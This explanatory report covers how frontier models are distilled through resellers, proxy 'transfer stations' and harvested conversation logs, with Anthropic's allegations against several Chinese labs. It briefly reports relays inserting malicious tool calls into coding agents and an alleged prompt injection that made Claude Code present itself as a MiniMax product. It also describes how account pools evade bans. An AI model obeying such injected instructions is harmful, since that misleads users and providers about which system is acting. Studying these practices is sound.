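# Training AI models on conversations harvested through resellers and proxy accounts: mechanisms, defences and the limits of the evidence

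## What distillation is and who may use a frontier model

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers have used the technique for more than a decade, mostly to turn a large, slow model into a smaller one that costs less to run. It became controversial once companies began selling access to frontier models, the most capable language models of the day, because anyone who can buy a model's answers can also train on them.

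In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models on a large scale. Its report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) put the traffic at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven labs based in China. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

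### Basic terms

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive responses. A request and its response make up one exchange. Providers measure the size of a campaign by its number of exchanges, although an exchange can range from a single line of text to many pages of code.

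Many current models write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Providers often hide the trace or show customers only a summary.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer takes example responses and adjusts the student's weights to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. A developer can use a stored exchange directly in SFT. It is less directly useful in RL, because a teacher can supply tasks or grade attempts but the student has to write the attempts itself. Writing them takes most of the computation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post on the February accusations.

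### Two forms of distillation

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. It starts from the probabilities that a trained classifier assigns to wrong answers. Given a picture of a BMW, an image model may assign a very low probability to "garbage truck" and one many times lower to "carrot". The ratios between these probabilities contain information about how the model generalises, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

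To use that information, the developer has the student match the teacher's whole distribution. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, *z* for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities become large enough to affect training. The student then minimises

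$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

where *q* is the teacher's distribution and *p* the student's, both at the same temperature. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. A developer who also knows the correct answers can add a second term for them. In that case Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft term by *T*², because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/*T*².

Their test on images of handwritten digits shows how much information is in the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

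Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, carried the idea over to machine translation, where the output is a whole sentence. One option is to apply the soft loss at every word position. But Kim and Rush also wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over complete sentences, and the exact loss then needs a term for every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 2.5 billion two-word strings alone. They therefore had the teacher write one translation of each source sentence and trained the student on that text. For a source or prompt *s* and a teacher's text *ŷ* of *J* tokens, the loss is

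$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid s, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

Each term is the log of the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. This is the ordinary SFT loss, applied to text written by a machine instead of a person. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, calls matching probabilities word by word "soft distillation" and training on the text alone "hard distillation".

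Hard distillation discards the teacher's probabilities, as an example with a three-word vocabulary shows. Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the", and the teacher gives "stove" a probability of 0.6, "hob" 0.3 and "shelf" 0.1. Student A has exactly these probabilities, while Student B swaps those for "hob" and "shelf". The soft loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.90 for A and 1.12 for B, so training corrects B. If the developer has only the word the teacher wrote, "stove", the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51, for both students and doesn't reveal B's mistake. Further training on this one example pushes both students towards putting all their probability on "stove".

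Repeating the question many times would bring the average hard loss closer to the soft one, because the teacher would write "hob" about three times in ten. Kim and Rush likewise note that sentences sampled from the teacher give an estimate of the full loss. For long texts, though, the samples cover very little of the teacher's probability. In their German-to-English system, the translation the teacher picked had on average 1.3% of the total probability, and the best five together had 2.8%.

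Kim and Rush showed that a student model can learn a great deal from its teacher's text alone. Hard distillation beat the word-by-word soft version on English to German translation and roughly equalled it on Thai to English, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. But they controlled the teacher and were teaching a single skill, so their result is little evidence of how much a general assistant gains from somebody else's stored conversations.

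Soft distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but a closed model's API normally returns only the text the model generates. For this reason, Interconnects calls the technical form of distillation impossible through an API and instead describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model has written. Even with full access to the probabilities, soft distillation would face a practical obstacle, since its loss compares the two models token by token and therefore requires both to divide text into the same tokens. Hard distillation doesn't require this, because the developer splits the teacher's text into whatever tokens the student uses.

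### Theft of weights, break-ins and scraping

Distillation gives a developer text from the teacher model, not a copy of its weights, though news of "stolen" models can suggest otherwise. Someone who copies the weights can run the teacher without training anything. A developer who distils it still needs a student model, computing power and some skill in choosing the data; Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

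A developer can distil a model without breaking into the provider's systems, either by sending requests that the provider's servers handle as usual or by buying copies of conversations from an intermediary they passed through. The accounts behind those requests may well be fraudulent. Anthropic alleges that proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and that they use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A stolen key primarily harms the customer who is billed for its use.

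Web scraping is the automated copying of web pages, usually ones already published. A scraper may collect chatbot answers, but only those that people have posted. Someone with an account can choose what to ask, including thousands of varied questions that target the one skill the student model lacks.

Providers' contracts mostly treat these acts separately. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has separate clauses on training models, reverse engineering, scraping and gaining unauthorised access to systems. Google likewise lists extracting parameter weights separately from developing competing models. OpenAI's distinction is less clear, because the May 2025 edition of its Services Agreement defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", which arguably also covers the mass collection of answers.

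### Technique, contract and law

Arguments about distillation often conflate three questions: whether the technique is legitimate, whether a particular use of it breaches a contract, and whether that use is unlawful. A developer's conduct can be acceptable on one of these points and not on another.

Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" in the same announcement in which it accuses the three Chinese labs, and notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In one early use at Google, Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech-recognition models into one. The single model classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for an ordinary model of the same size. According to Interconnects, synthetic data in general is arguably the most useful single method AI researchers have for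 improving models day to day.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, API customers own the outputs they receive but may not use the service to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models". They also may not resell the service without approval, or support anyone else's attempt to do either. Customers therefore may not train whatever model they like on outputs they own. Their ownership is also conditional, because Anthropic assigns its rights in outputs subject to the customer's compliance with the terms.

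Under Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers may use Claude's outputs to train tools such as sentiment classifiers, summarisers and search tools, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. Anthropic's reasons are that a model built from Claude's answers will lack Claude's safeguards, and that customers should not use Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. The page is not entirely consistent, because it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", and a sentiment classifier that learns from Claude's labels uses them as training targets.

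OpenAI and Google have similar rules. The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement gives customers ownership of their output but forbids them to use it to develop competing models. It makes an exception for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its services. It also exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell them. This exemption is narrower than Anthropic's, which does not limit distribution. A newer edition took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI's consumer terms of the same date keep the ban on competing models and also prohibit automated extraction of output. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bars customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it, and ConductAtlas still lists that restriction in its summary of Google's terms.

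For years these clauses had little visible effect. According to Interconnects, academics and builders of open models in the United States worried about them in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded during 2024, and as of February 2026 providers had taken no action against any of the smaller developers. A contract also binds only those who accept it. A developer that opens accounts under false names has at least clicked through the terms, but one that buys stored conversations from a broker may never have seen them. In that case, the provider's clearest complaint is against the broker.

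Whether any of this is unlawful depends less on the training than on how the developer got the text. A provider's copyright claim would be weak. Terms.Law's *How do other AI platforms compare?* (2024) notes that the US Copyright Office requires human authorship, which purely machine-written output lacks. Paying with a stolen card or using a stolen key can be an offence even if nobody trains anything. "Illicit distillation" is the providers' term and doesn't settle whether the practice is illegal. Anthropic defines it as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorisation. In February the company described the alleged conduct as a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

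### Countries and owners

Separately from their training clauses, all three American providers limit where customers may use their models. OpenAI allows use only in a list of supported countries and territories, Google only in available regions, and Anthropic only in the places in its Supported Regions Policy. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025 that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were outside Anthropic's supported regions. Anthropic can also require customers to help verify their identity.

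That month, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Companies from these regions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Under the new rule, a Singapore company majority-owned by a Chinese company lost access, wherever its staff and customers were. Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said such companies could use distillation to advance their own AI development.

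Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products were already unavailable in China when Anthropic introduced its rule. Anthropic went further by restricting sales according to who owns the customer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore overstates the change when it describes the rule as the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

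A user can break the regional rules without distilling anything, as a programmer in Shanghai does by using Claude through a reseller to fix a bug. An American graduate student who trains an open chatbot on Claude's answers is in a permitted region but breaches the training clause. Ordinary requests and distillation requests can reach the provider through the same accounts. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

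## How access to frontier models is resold

A programmer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude can buy credit from a proxy service, which Chinese developers call a transfer station (中转站). Zilan Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this market in the newsletter ChinaTalk, drawing on informal conversations and desk research. The services advertise publicly on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram. Their customers include professors, students, hobbyists and companies that route internal work through the services.

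### The path of a request

The programmer pays in renminbi through WeChat or Alipay and has a coding tool send its requests to the proxy's server instead of Anthropic's. A request usually contains the programmer's instruction, the relevant code and the earlier turns of the conversation. It is encrypted on its way to the proxy. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proxy, which the paper calls a relay, then decrypts the request and forwards it over a second encrypted connection. The operator can therefore read the whole text, store it, change it or send it to a different model. If the programmer bought from a small seller that resells a larger proxy's access, more than one operator may be able to do this.

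The proxy picks an account from its pool and forwards the request with that account's credentials. Anthropic receives the text and can store it too. It also has the account's registration and payment details, the time, and the network address the request came from, but these belong to the proxy or its account, not the programmer. If the proxy uses a stolen key, the account belongs to a real company. The network address may be in Singapore, which Qian notes had the highest use of Claude per person in April 2026.

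Claude's answer returns by the same route. Once the proxy has saved it with the request, the operator has a complete exchange. If the programmer is using a coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, the record also includes those actions and often shows whether the fix worked. The programmer receives an answer, a model name and a token count, and the operator can alter any of them. Wu and colleagues could not test for storage, because a correct answer looks the same whether or not the operator kept a copy.

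They checked 3,332 responses to simple coding and setup requests for tampering and confirmed no harmful insertions. That doesn't rule out attacks on agents with access to files and passwords. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, nine of which inserted malicious tool calls and 18 of which misused credentials that passed through them.

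### The trades behind a proxy

According to Qian, almost nobody runs the whole supply chain. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, using foreign phone numbers from SMS verification platforms. Card merchants provide ways to pay an American company from inside China, and identity brokers handle document and selfie checks. Technical specialists study the provider's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The proxy operator buys from these suppliers, takes payment from customers, routes their requests and replaces accounts as they fail. Some of its customers are resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals on Taobao.

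Operators can also use ready-made software. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services through the code repositories of academic papers, and 11 of them ran on the open-source program One API or its derivative New API. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) calls both programs legitimate products for spreading requests across a set of API credentials, so finding either on a server is weak evidence of fraud.

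### Authorised and unauthorised channels

Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI are cloud platforms that sell their own or other developers' models through documented channels. OpenRouter is a routing service that gives customers one interface to many providers. Like a transfer station, it sits between the customer and the provider, and it does much the same technical job. *KeyPooling* (2026) cites an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's language-model tokens in May 2026.

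Zhang and colleagues call a service a "shadow API" if it gets around regional limits, sells access on its own credentials or credits, and doesn't document where it sends requests. This definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing, and gateways that companies run with their own keys. The researchers found 17 shadow APIs. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the results were written up, so a customer whose conversations leak from such a service may have nobody to sue.

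Unauthorised access can still happen through an authorised platform. Anthropic says proxy networks spread their fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's API and third-party clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, a fraudulent account can look like any other new customer's until someone connects it to the network's other accounts.

### Why the price is so low

According to Qian, tokens that cost $1 at the official rate usually sell for 1 RMB. At about 7 RMB to the dollar, that is 14 cents, a discount of 86%. Some offers go much lower. An investigation by Matt Lenhard, quoted by the link blogger skybrian in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, found $3,333 of official Anthropic credit on sale for 425 RMB, or about $61.

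Operators can't buy access at list price and sell it at these rates, so they must get it more cheaply. One way is through flat-rate subscriptions such as Anthropic's $200 monthly plan, which allows far more use than $200 would buy at per-token prices. An operator can split the plan among several customers using hourly quotas. Operators also resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts meant for companies or universities.

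Free credit is another source of resold access. *Free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells sign-up security, describes a service named Poison Claude that pools accounts carrying Amazon's $100 bonus credit for new customers. Its website advertises access at 5–15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had only 881 users. Start-ups can get larger credits, with Anthropic offering between $25,000 and $100,000 and Google up to $350,000. A second reseller claimed to use start-up credit.

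Some people repackage free products instead of credits. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn a free chat page or coding tool into an API, 93% of them created in 2026. One project turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot into a back end for coding tools. About 19% of the routes they traced could choose or rotate between accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms they could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. These counts of published code don't show how much traffic the projects carry or how many sell access.

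Operators who use stolen cards and keys leave somebody else to pay. An operator may also pay with a valid card and reverse the charge after using the service. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it handled cases in which attackers connected exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims discovered and stopped the theft. Qian could not establish how much of the market's supply is stolen.

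To compare these sources, suppose a customer uses tokens worth $1,000 at list price and pays the proxy 1,000 RMB, or about $143. The $200 subscription and the $100 credit are real offers. The other inputs are invented, because nobody has published an operator's accounts.

| Source of the capacity | Assumption | Operator's cost | Left from $143 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | Full list price | $1,000 | −$857 |
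| Shared subscription | A $200 plan yields $2,000 of use at list price | $100 | $43 |
| Free cloud credit | An account with $100 of credit costs $5 | $50 | $93 |
| Stolen key | The key costs $20 | $20 | $123 |
| Cheaper model | The substitute costs 5% as much | $50 | $93 |

The example leaves out wages, servers and payment fees. It also assumes that every account lasts until its credit runs out. If the provider bans accounts after they have used, on average, half their credit, the operator needs 20 accounts instead of 10, and the $93 falls to $43.

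Operators can also overstate how much a customer has used. Wu and colleagues sent the same short question to OpenAI's official API, which counted 36 input tokens, and to three relays, which each counted over 4,400. The one relay that let them check their balance had charged for the extra tokens. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relays had added hidden instructions to the request or simply reported a false count. Costs can also rise without deception, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed for the same account, and a proxy that keeps switching accounts loses that discount.

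### Whether logs are the real business

The operator's remaining source of income is the stored conversations. Qian reports that several Chinese developers have said cheap access is there to attract customers and the actual profit comes from the logs. Developers call the combined business "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃) because the operator earns from reselling access, then from swapping models and inflating token counts, and finally from the logs.

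In the example, an operator with cheap enough accounts makes a profit without selling any logs, although Qian considers log sales necessary to reach prices of 5% or 10% of the official rate. Poison Claude attributes prices in that range to bonus credits alone. Log sales could in principle support an operator that paid full price, but they would have to bring in $857 for every $1,000 of use. A single buyer would have little reason to pay that much for second-hand conversations. Five buyers of the same logs would need to pay about $171 each, which is less implausible, but there is no published price to compare it with.

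The direct evidence is also thin. Qian writes that systematic harvesting and sale by proxy operators "remains unverified", but later in the same article says the data "demonstrably" enters downstream markets. The article's strongest evidence is a few datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, that contain reasoning outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 and name no clear source. These datasets show that such text circulates, but anyone with an account could have produced it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Qian's report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Okta also names log sales as a source of income, but it cites ChinaTalk, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

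In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some proxy networks save their users' conversations and sell them to AI labs. This is stronger evidence that the trade exists, but Anthropic is an interested party and gave no prices or volumes. The report also doesn't establish whether a typical operator earns more from selling logs than from reselling access.

### Proxies that serve a different model

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in their study, buying access to eight models from each. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with none from Anthropic. Qian's article and some later coverage cite the study as evidence of widespread substitution, and Qian wrongly says that it audited all 17 services.

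The researchers identified models with LLMmap, a program that sends each model a set of questions and compares the answers with profiles of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations of service and model matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial with models the researchers controlled, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

The 45.83% does not measure how often services substituted a cheaper model. In four of the eleven failures, the best match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Two services' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. A model that small is very unlikely to score that high. The matches are good evidence that these services differed from the official one,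 but they don't reliably identify GLM-4-9B as the model that wrote the answers.

In the study's most quoted result, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three proxies. Its fingerprint matched the advertised model every time, so customers can evidently get the right model and still receive much worse answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the proxies had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money.

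Wu and colleagues ran a newer test, published in November 2026, on 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it answered reliably and that at least two of three cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each question five times. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave detectably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is at best weak evidence of a link with price. Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between price and accuracy.

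The worst relay got 41% of the Opus 5 questions right, while the official model got all of them right. When the researchers tested again 11 to 18 days later, six services still differed from the official API, but some individual differences had disappeared and new ones had appeared. Altered instructions could explain part of the gap, since one relay seemed to add a coding program's instructions to requests.

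The test also misses some substitution. In simulations where a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, answered a quarter of the requests meant for Astra, the test flagged a problem only 4% of the time. The sample included only services with English websites that took cards or PayPal, so the figures may not apply to the Chinese-language market that Qian describes.

### What substitution does to the logs

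If a proxy sent a quarter of its "Claude Opus" requests to a weaker model, a developer who buys the logs will have a quarter of the examples training the student to imitate that weaker model. The researchers could put the same questions to the official API and compare the answers, but a buyer with a file of old conversations has to judge the answers as they stand. The simulation with Luna suggests that a related model could easily pass for the one on the label.

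The logs would still be worth something because they contain real requests from working programmers, which are hard to invent. In coding work, a passing test is also useful whichever model wrote the code. A buyer can discard the answers and send the requests to a teacher model it trusts. It then has to pay for new answers, so the logs are worth only what good requests would sell for, rather than the price of Opus's output.

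Operators who know which model handled each request can label their logs honestly, and a developer that runs its own proxy has no reason to deceive itself. An operator that earns most of its income from selling high-quality logs also has a reason to serve the real model. The more often proxies substitute other models, the less plausible it is that selling logs is their main business, unless their buyers cannot tell the difference. Substitution also affects the providers' figures, because a request that a proxy diverts to another company's model is missing from Anthropic's count of exchanges.

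### Account pools and bans

In its February report, Anthropic called the networks behind these services "hydra clusters" and described one with 20,000 accounts. If a network that size handled 2 million requests a day (an invented figure), spread evenly, each account would handle 100. Banning one account would shift its 100 daily requests to the other 19,999. One API can retry a failed request automatically, so the customer might not notice the ban. The operator would lose what it paid for the account and any credit left on it.

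Banning a whole pool at once hurts the operator more, but may not stop the traffic for long. In a campaign Anthropic described in September, it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba, the developer behind the traffic, quickly moved to a second pool. Some of its accounts had also carried requests from other developers. Qian estimates that the supply chain can set up a replacement proxy within hours, because a ban doesn't remove the account merchants or the customers.

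Qian also objects that Anthropic and a White House memo of April 2026 treat the proxy networks as something a few Chinese labs built for extraction, when most of the demand comes from people who just want to use the models. The criticism is only partly fair to Anthropic, whose February report describes the labs as customers of commercial proxy services. But Anthropic's own cases show that demand for uses other than extraction can be large. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio that got access through resellers used Claude to send about 2.36 million messages from invented people on dating apps.

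## How conversations reach another developer's training data

Suppose a developer in Beijing wants to train its model on Claude's answers so that it gets better at fixing failing software tests. The developer first needs requests to send to Claude. Its staff can write them, or it can use requests from people who have failing tests. Anthropic's February report dealt mainly with requests that developers had written for the purpose. In September, Anthropic also described four ways of using other people's conversations.

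| Route | Who wrote the prompt | Who stored Claude's answer | What the user knew | Developers Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction requests | The developer | The developer | No outside user took part | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax |
| Bought logs | A customer of an app or reseller | The intermediary, which then sold it | Often not that anyone kept or sold the conversation | SenseTime |
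| The developer's own proxy | A customer of the proxy | The proxy, as Anthropic infers | Not who owned the proxy | MiniMax |
| Relaying | A user of the developer's own model | The developer, for at least some exchanges | Probably not that Claude was answering | Moonshot, DeepSeek |
| Replaying | A user of the developer's own model | The developer | Probably not that the conversation later went to Claude | Xiaomi |

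Relaying happens while the user waits, and the user receives Claude's answer. In replaying, the developer sends Claude a stored conversation after the user has received an answer from the model they chose.

### Extraction requests

To run an extraction campaign, a developer picks a skill, writes a prompt template for it and uses a program to produce thousands of variations. The program sends these through an account pool and saves the answers. Anthropic's February report paraphrases one such template, in which the developer tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Anybody might send such a prompt once, but in the campaigns, variations on such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times.

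The developers send prompts largely automatically. According to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the developers' systems switch to another access path when a provider blocks one, and test the quality of the answers in case the provider has started to degrade them. Help Net Security's summary of the advisory, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), adds that central systems choose between APIs, cloud platforms and routing services according to which has quota left.

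DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three in the February report, at over 150,000 exchanges. In some requests, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, step by step. Such an explanation may differ from how the model reached the answer, but a student model can still train on it. In other requests, Claude graded answers against a rubric, producing scores that DeepSeek could use as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. From these requests, Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek probably wanted the alternatives to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

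Moonshot held over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts of different types. It concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools or operate a computer. Later, it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges, and focused on coding agents and tool use. Anthropic detected it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is easy if a program sends the requests, since the operator may only need to change the model's name in a settings file.

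The speed of the switch is weaker evidence of extraction than it looks, because ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it comes out. If MiniMax was already running the proxy that Anthropic described in September, some of the redirected traffic could have come from the proxy's customers. Anthropic doesn't say when that proxy opened or whether the 13 million exchanges include its traffic. Anthropic attributes the campaign to MiniMax on other evidence, including a match with the company's public product roadmap.

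The three agencies also accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and say that these and other Chinese developers trained models on the outputs of GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They allege that MiniMax used prompt injections, which are instructions inserted into the text a model reads, to make Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. A possible reason is that answers in which Claude gives its own name are poor training examples for a model with a different name.

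The advisory is less reliable on details. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. The agencies may also have relied on information from the providers, in which case their support for Anthropic's account would not be independent.

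They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, its most successful model. US officials had already accused Moonshot over K3 in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the charge, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report gives much more detail about Moonshot than was public in July, but the Claude models it names in that case are from the Opus line, not Fable 5.

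### Logs bought from intermediaries

According to Anthropic's September report, SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that the company had bought from data vendors. Users had held these conversations through third-party applications or routing services, which logged and sold them.

This is the clearest named case of the trade in logs that Qian described in May but could not verify. Anthropic doesn't name the vendors or explain how it learned of a sale between two other parties. One likely explanation is that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs, so its requests would have contained the code and perhaps descriptions of the data. The joint advisory doesn't list SenseTime among the accused companies, so Anthropic is the only source for this case.

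A provider has little chance of spotting such a sale in its traffic. The original requests came from people who wanted the answers, and selling the file later sends nothing to Anthropic's servers. Banning the buyer's accounts doesn't remove its copy of the file. Any count of the requests a developer sent also leaves out the conversations it bought.

### MiniMax's alleged proxy

A developer that owns a proxy gets the logs without paying a vendor, and the proxy's customers cover some or all of the cost of the answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax built such a proxy through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The proxy sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to harvest exchanges for training.

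These facts fit other explanations almost as well. The proxy might exist simply to make money. Customers in China can buy Chinese models directly from their developers, so a proxy has most to gain from selling the American models they can't easily get. MiniMax would have to hide its ownership whatever it did with the conversations, because Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic does not report finding stored conversations from the proxy or evidence that MiniMax trained on any.

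MiniMax's earlier conduct makes the inference plausible. If the company did send 13 million extraction requests, as Anthropic alleges, it would be odd for it to let real coding sessions pass through its own servers and keep none of them. Still, this is the weakest of the September cases, because Anthropic infers the harvesting itself as well as its purpose.

### Relaying at Moonshot and DeepSeek

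Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some requests meant for its Kimi model to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests, the vast majority of them to Opus, through a proxy service's 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account carried an average of between five and six requests a day, no more than a light user might send.

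Many programmers use a model through a harness, the program that turns it into a coding agent. Claude Code is one, and programmers can connect it to other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. DeepSeek allegedly searched incoming requests for text that showed the use of such a harness, tagged the users, and relayed the requests of selected tagged users to Opus.

Anthropic describes the relaying in both cases as a way to collect training data. But a company might relay requests to give its customers better answers, or to cope when its own servers were full. A customer comparing Kimi with its rivals could have been impressed by an answer Claude wrote.

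The evidence that Moonshot intended to train on the relayed exchanges is fairly strong. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them and built software to recover Claude's hidden reasoning from them. A customer waiting for a bug fix has no use for that reasoning, so wanting to improve the service doesn't explain why Moonshot built the software. It remains unclear how much Moonshot saved, because "at least a portion" could mean 2% of the exchanges or all of them.

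It is also unclear how many of Moonshot's exchanges were relayed requests. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July. If Moonshot had relayed requests at the ten-day period's rate of 30,000 a day for all 92 days, the total would have been about 2.8 million, or 12% of the exchanges. Unless it relayed far more at other times, most of the traffic was something else, such as extraction requests or requests to process conversations that Moonshot had obtained elsewhere.

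The published case against DeepSeek is less complete. Anthropic describes both the relaying and software for extracting Claude's reasoning, but it connects the two less explicitly than it does for Moonshot. The claim that DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers to DeepSeek users' conversations appears only in a general summary. DeepSeek's choice to relay users of a coding harness doesn't establish that it was collecting training data. Those users produce valuable training data, but they are also the customers most likely to notice a bad answer, because their code stops working.

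A developer can use the same relayed exchange both to serve a paying customer and to train a model. If Moonshot and DeepSeek kept ordinary server records, those would show what share of the exchanges each company saved and where the copies went. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reported that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not respond to a request outside business hours.

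### Replaying at Xiaomi

As far as Anthropic could tell, Xiaomi's users got their answers from Xiaomi's own MiMo models. Xiaomi saved the full requests and responses, many of them from coding sessions, and later sent them to Claude to produce data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic observed over 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April 2026.

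The users already had their answers, so better service cannot explain this traffic. Anthropic says that Xiaomi also had Claude turn long conversations into cleaner exchanges, reconstruct the software environments in which programmers had been working, and judge the quality of some answers. Sending both models the same requests could also have been a way to test MiMo against Claude, but these other jobs look more like the preparation of training data.

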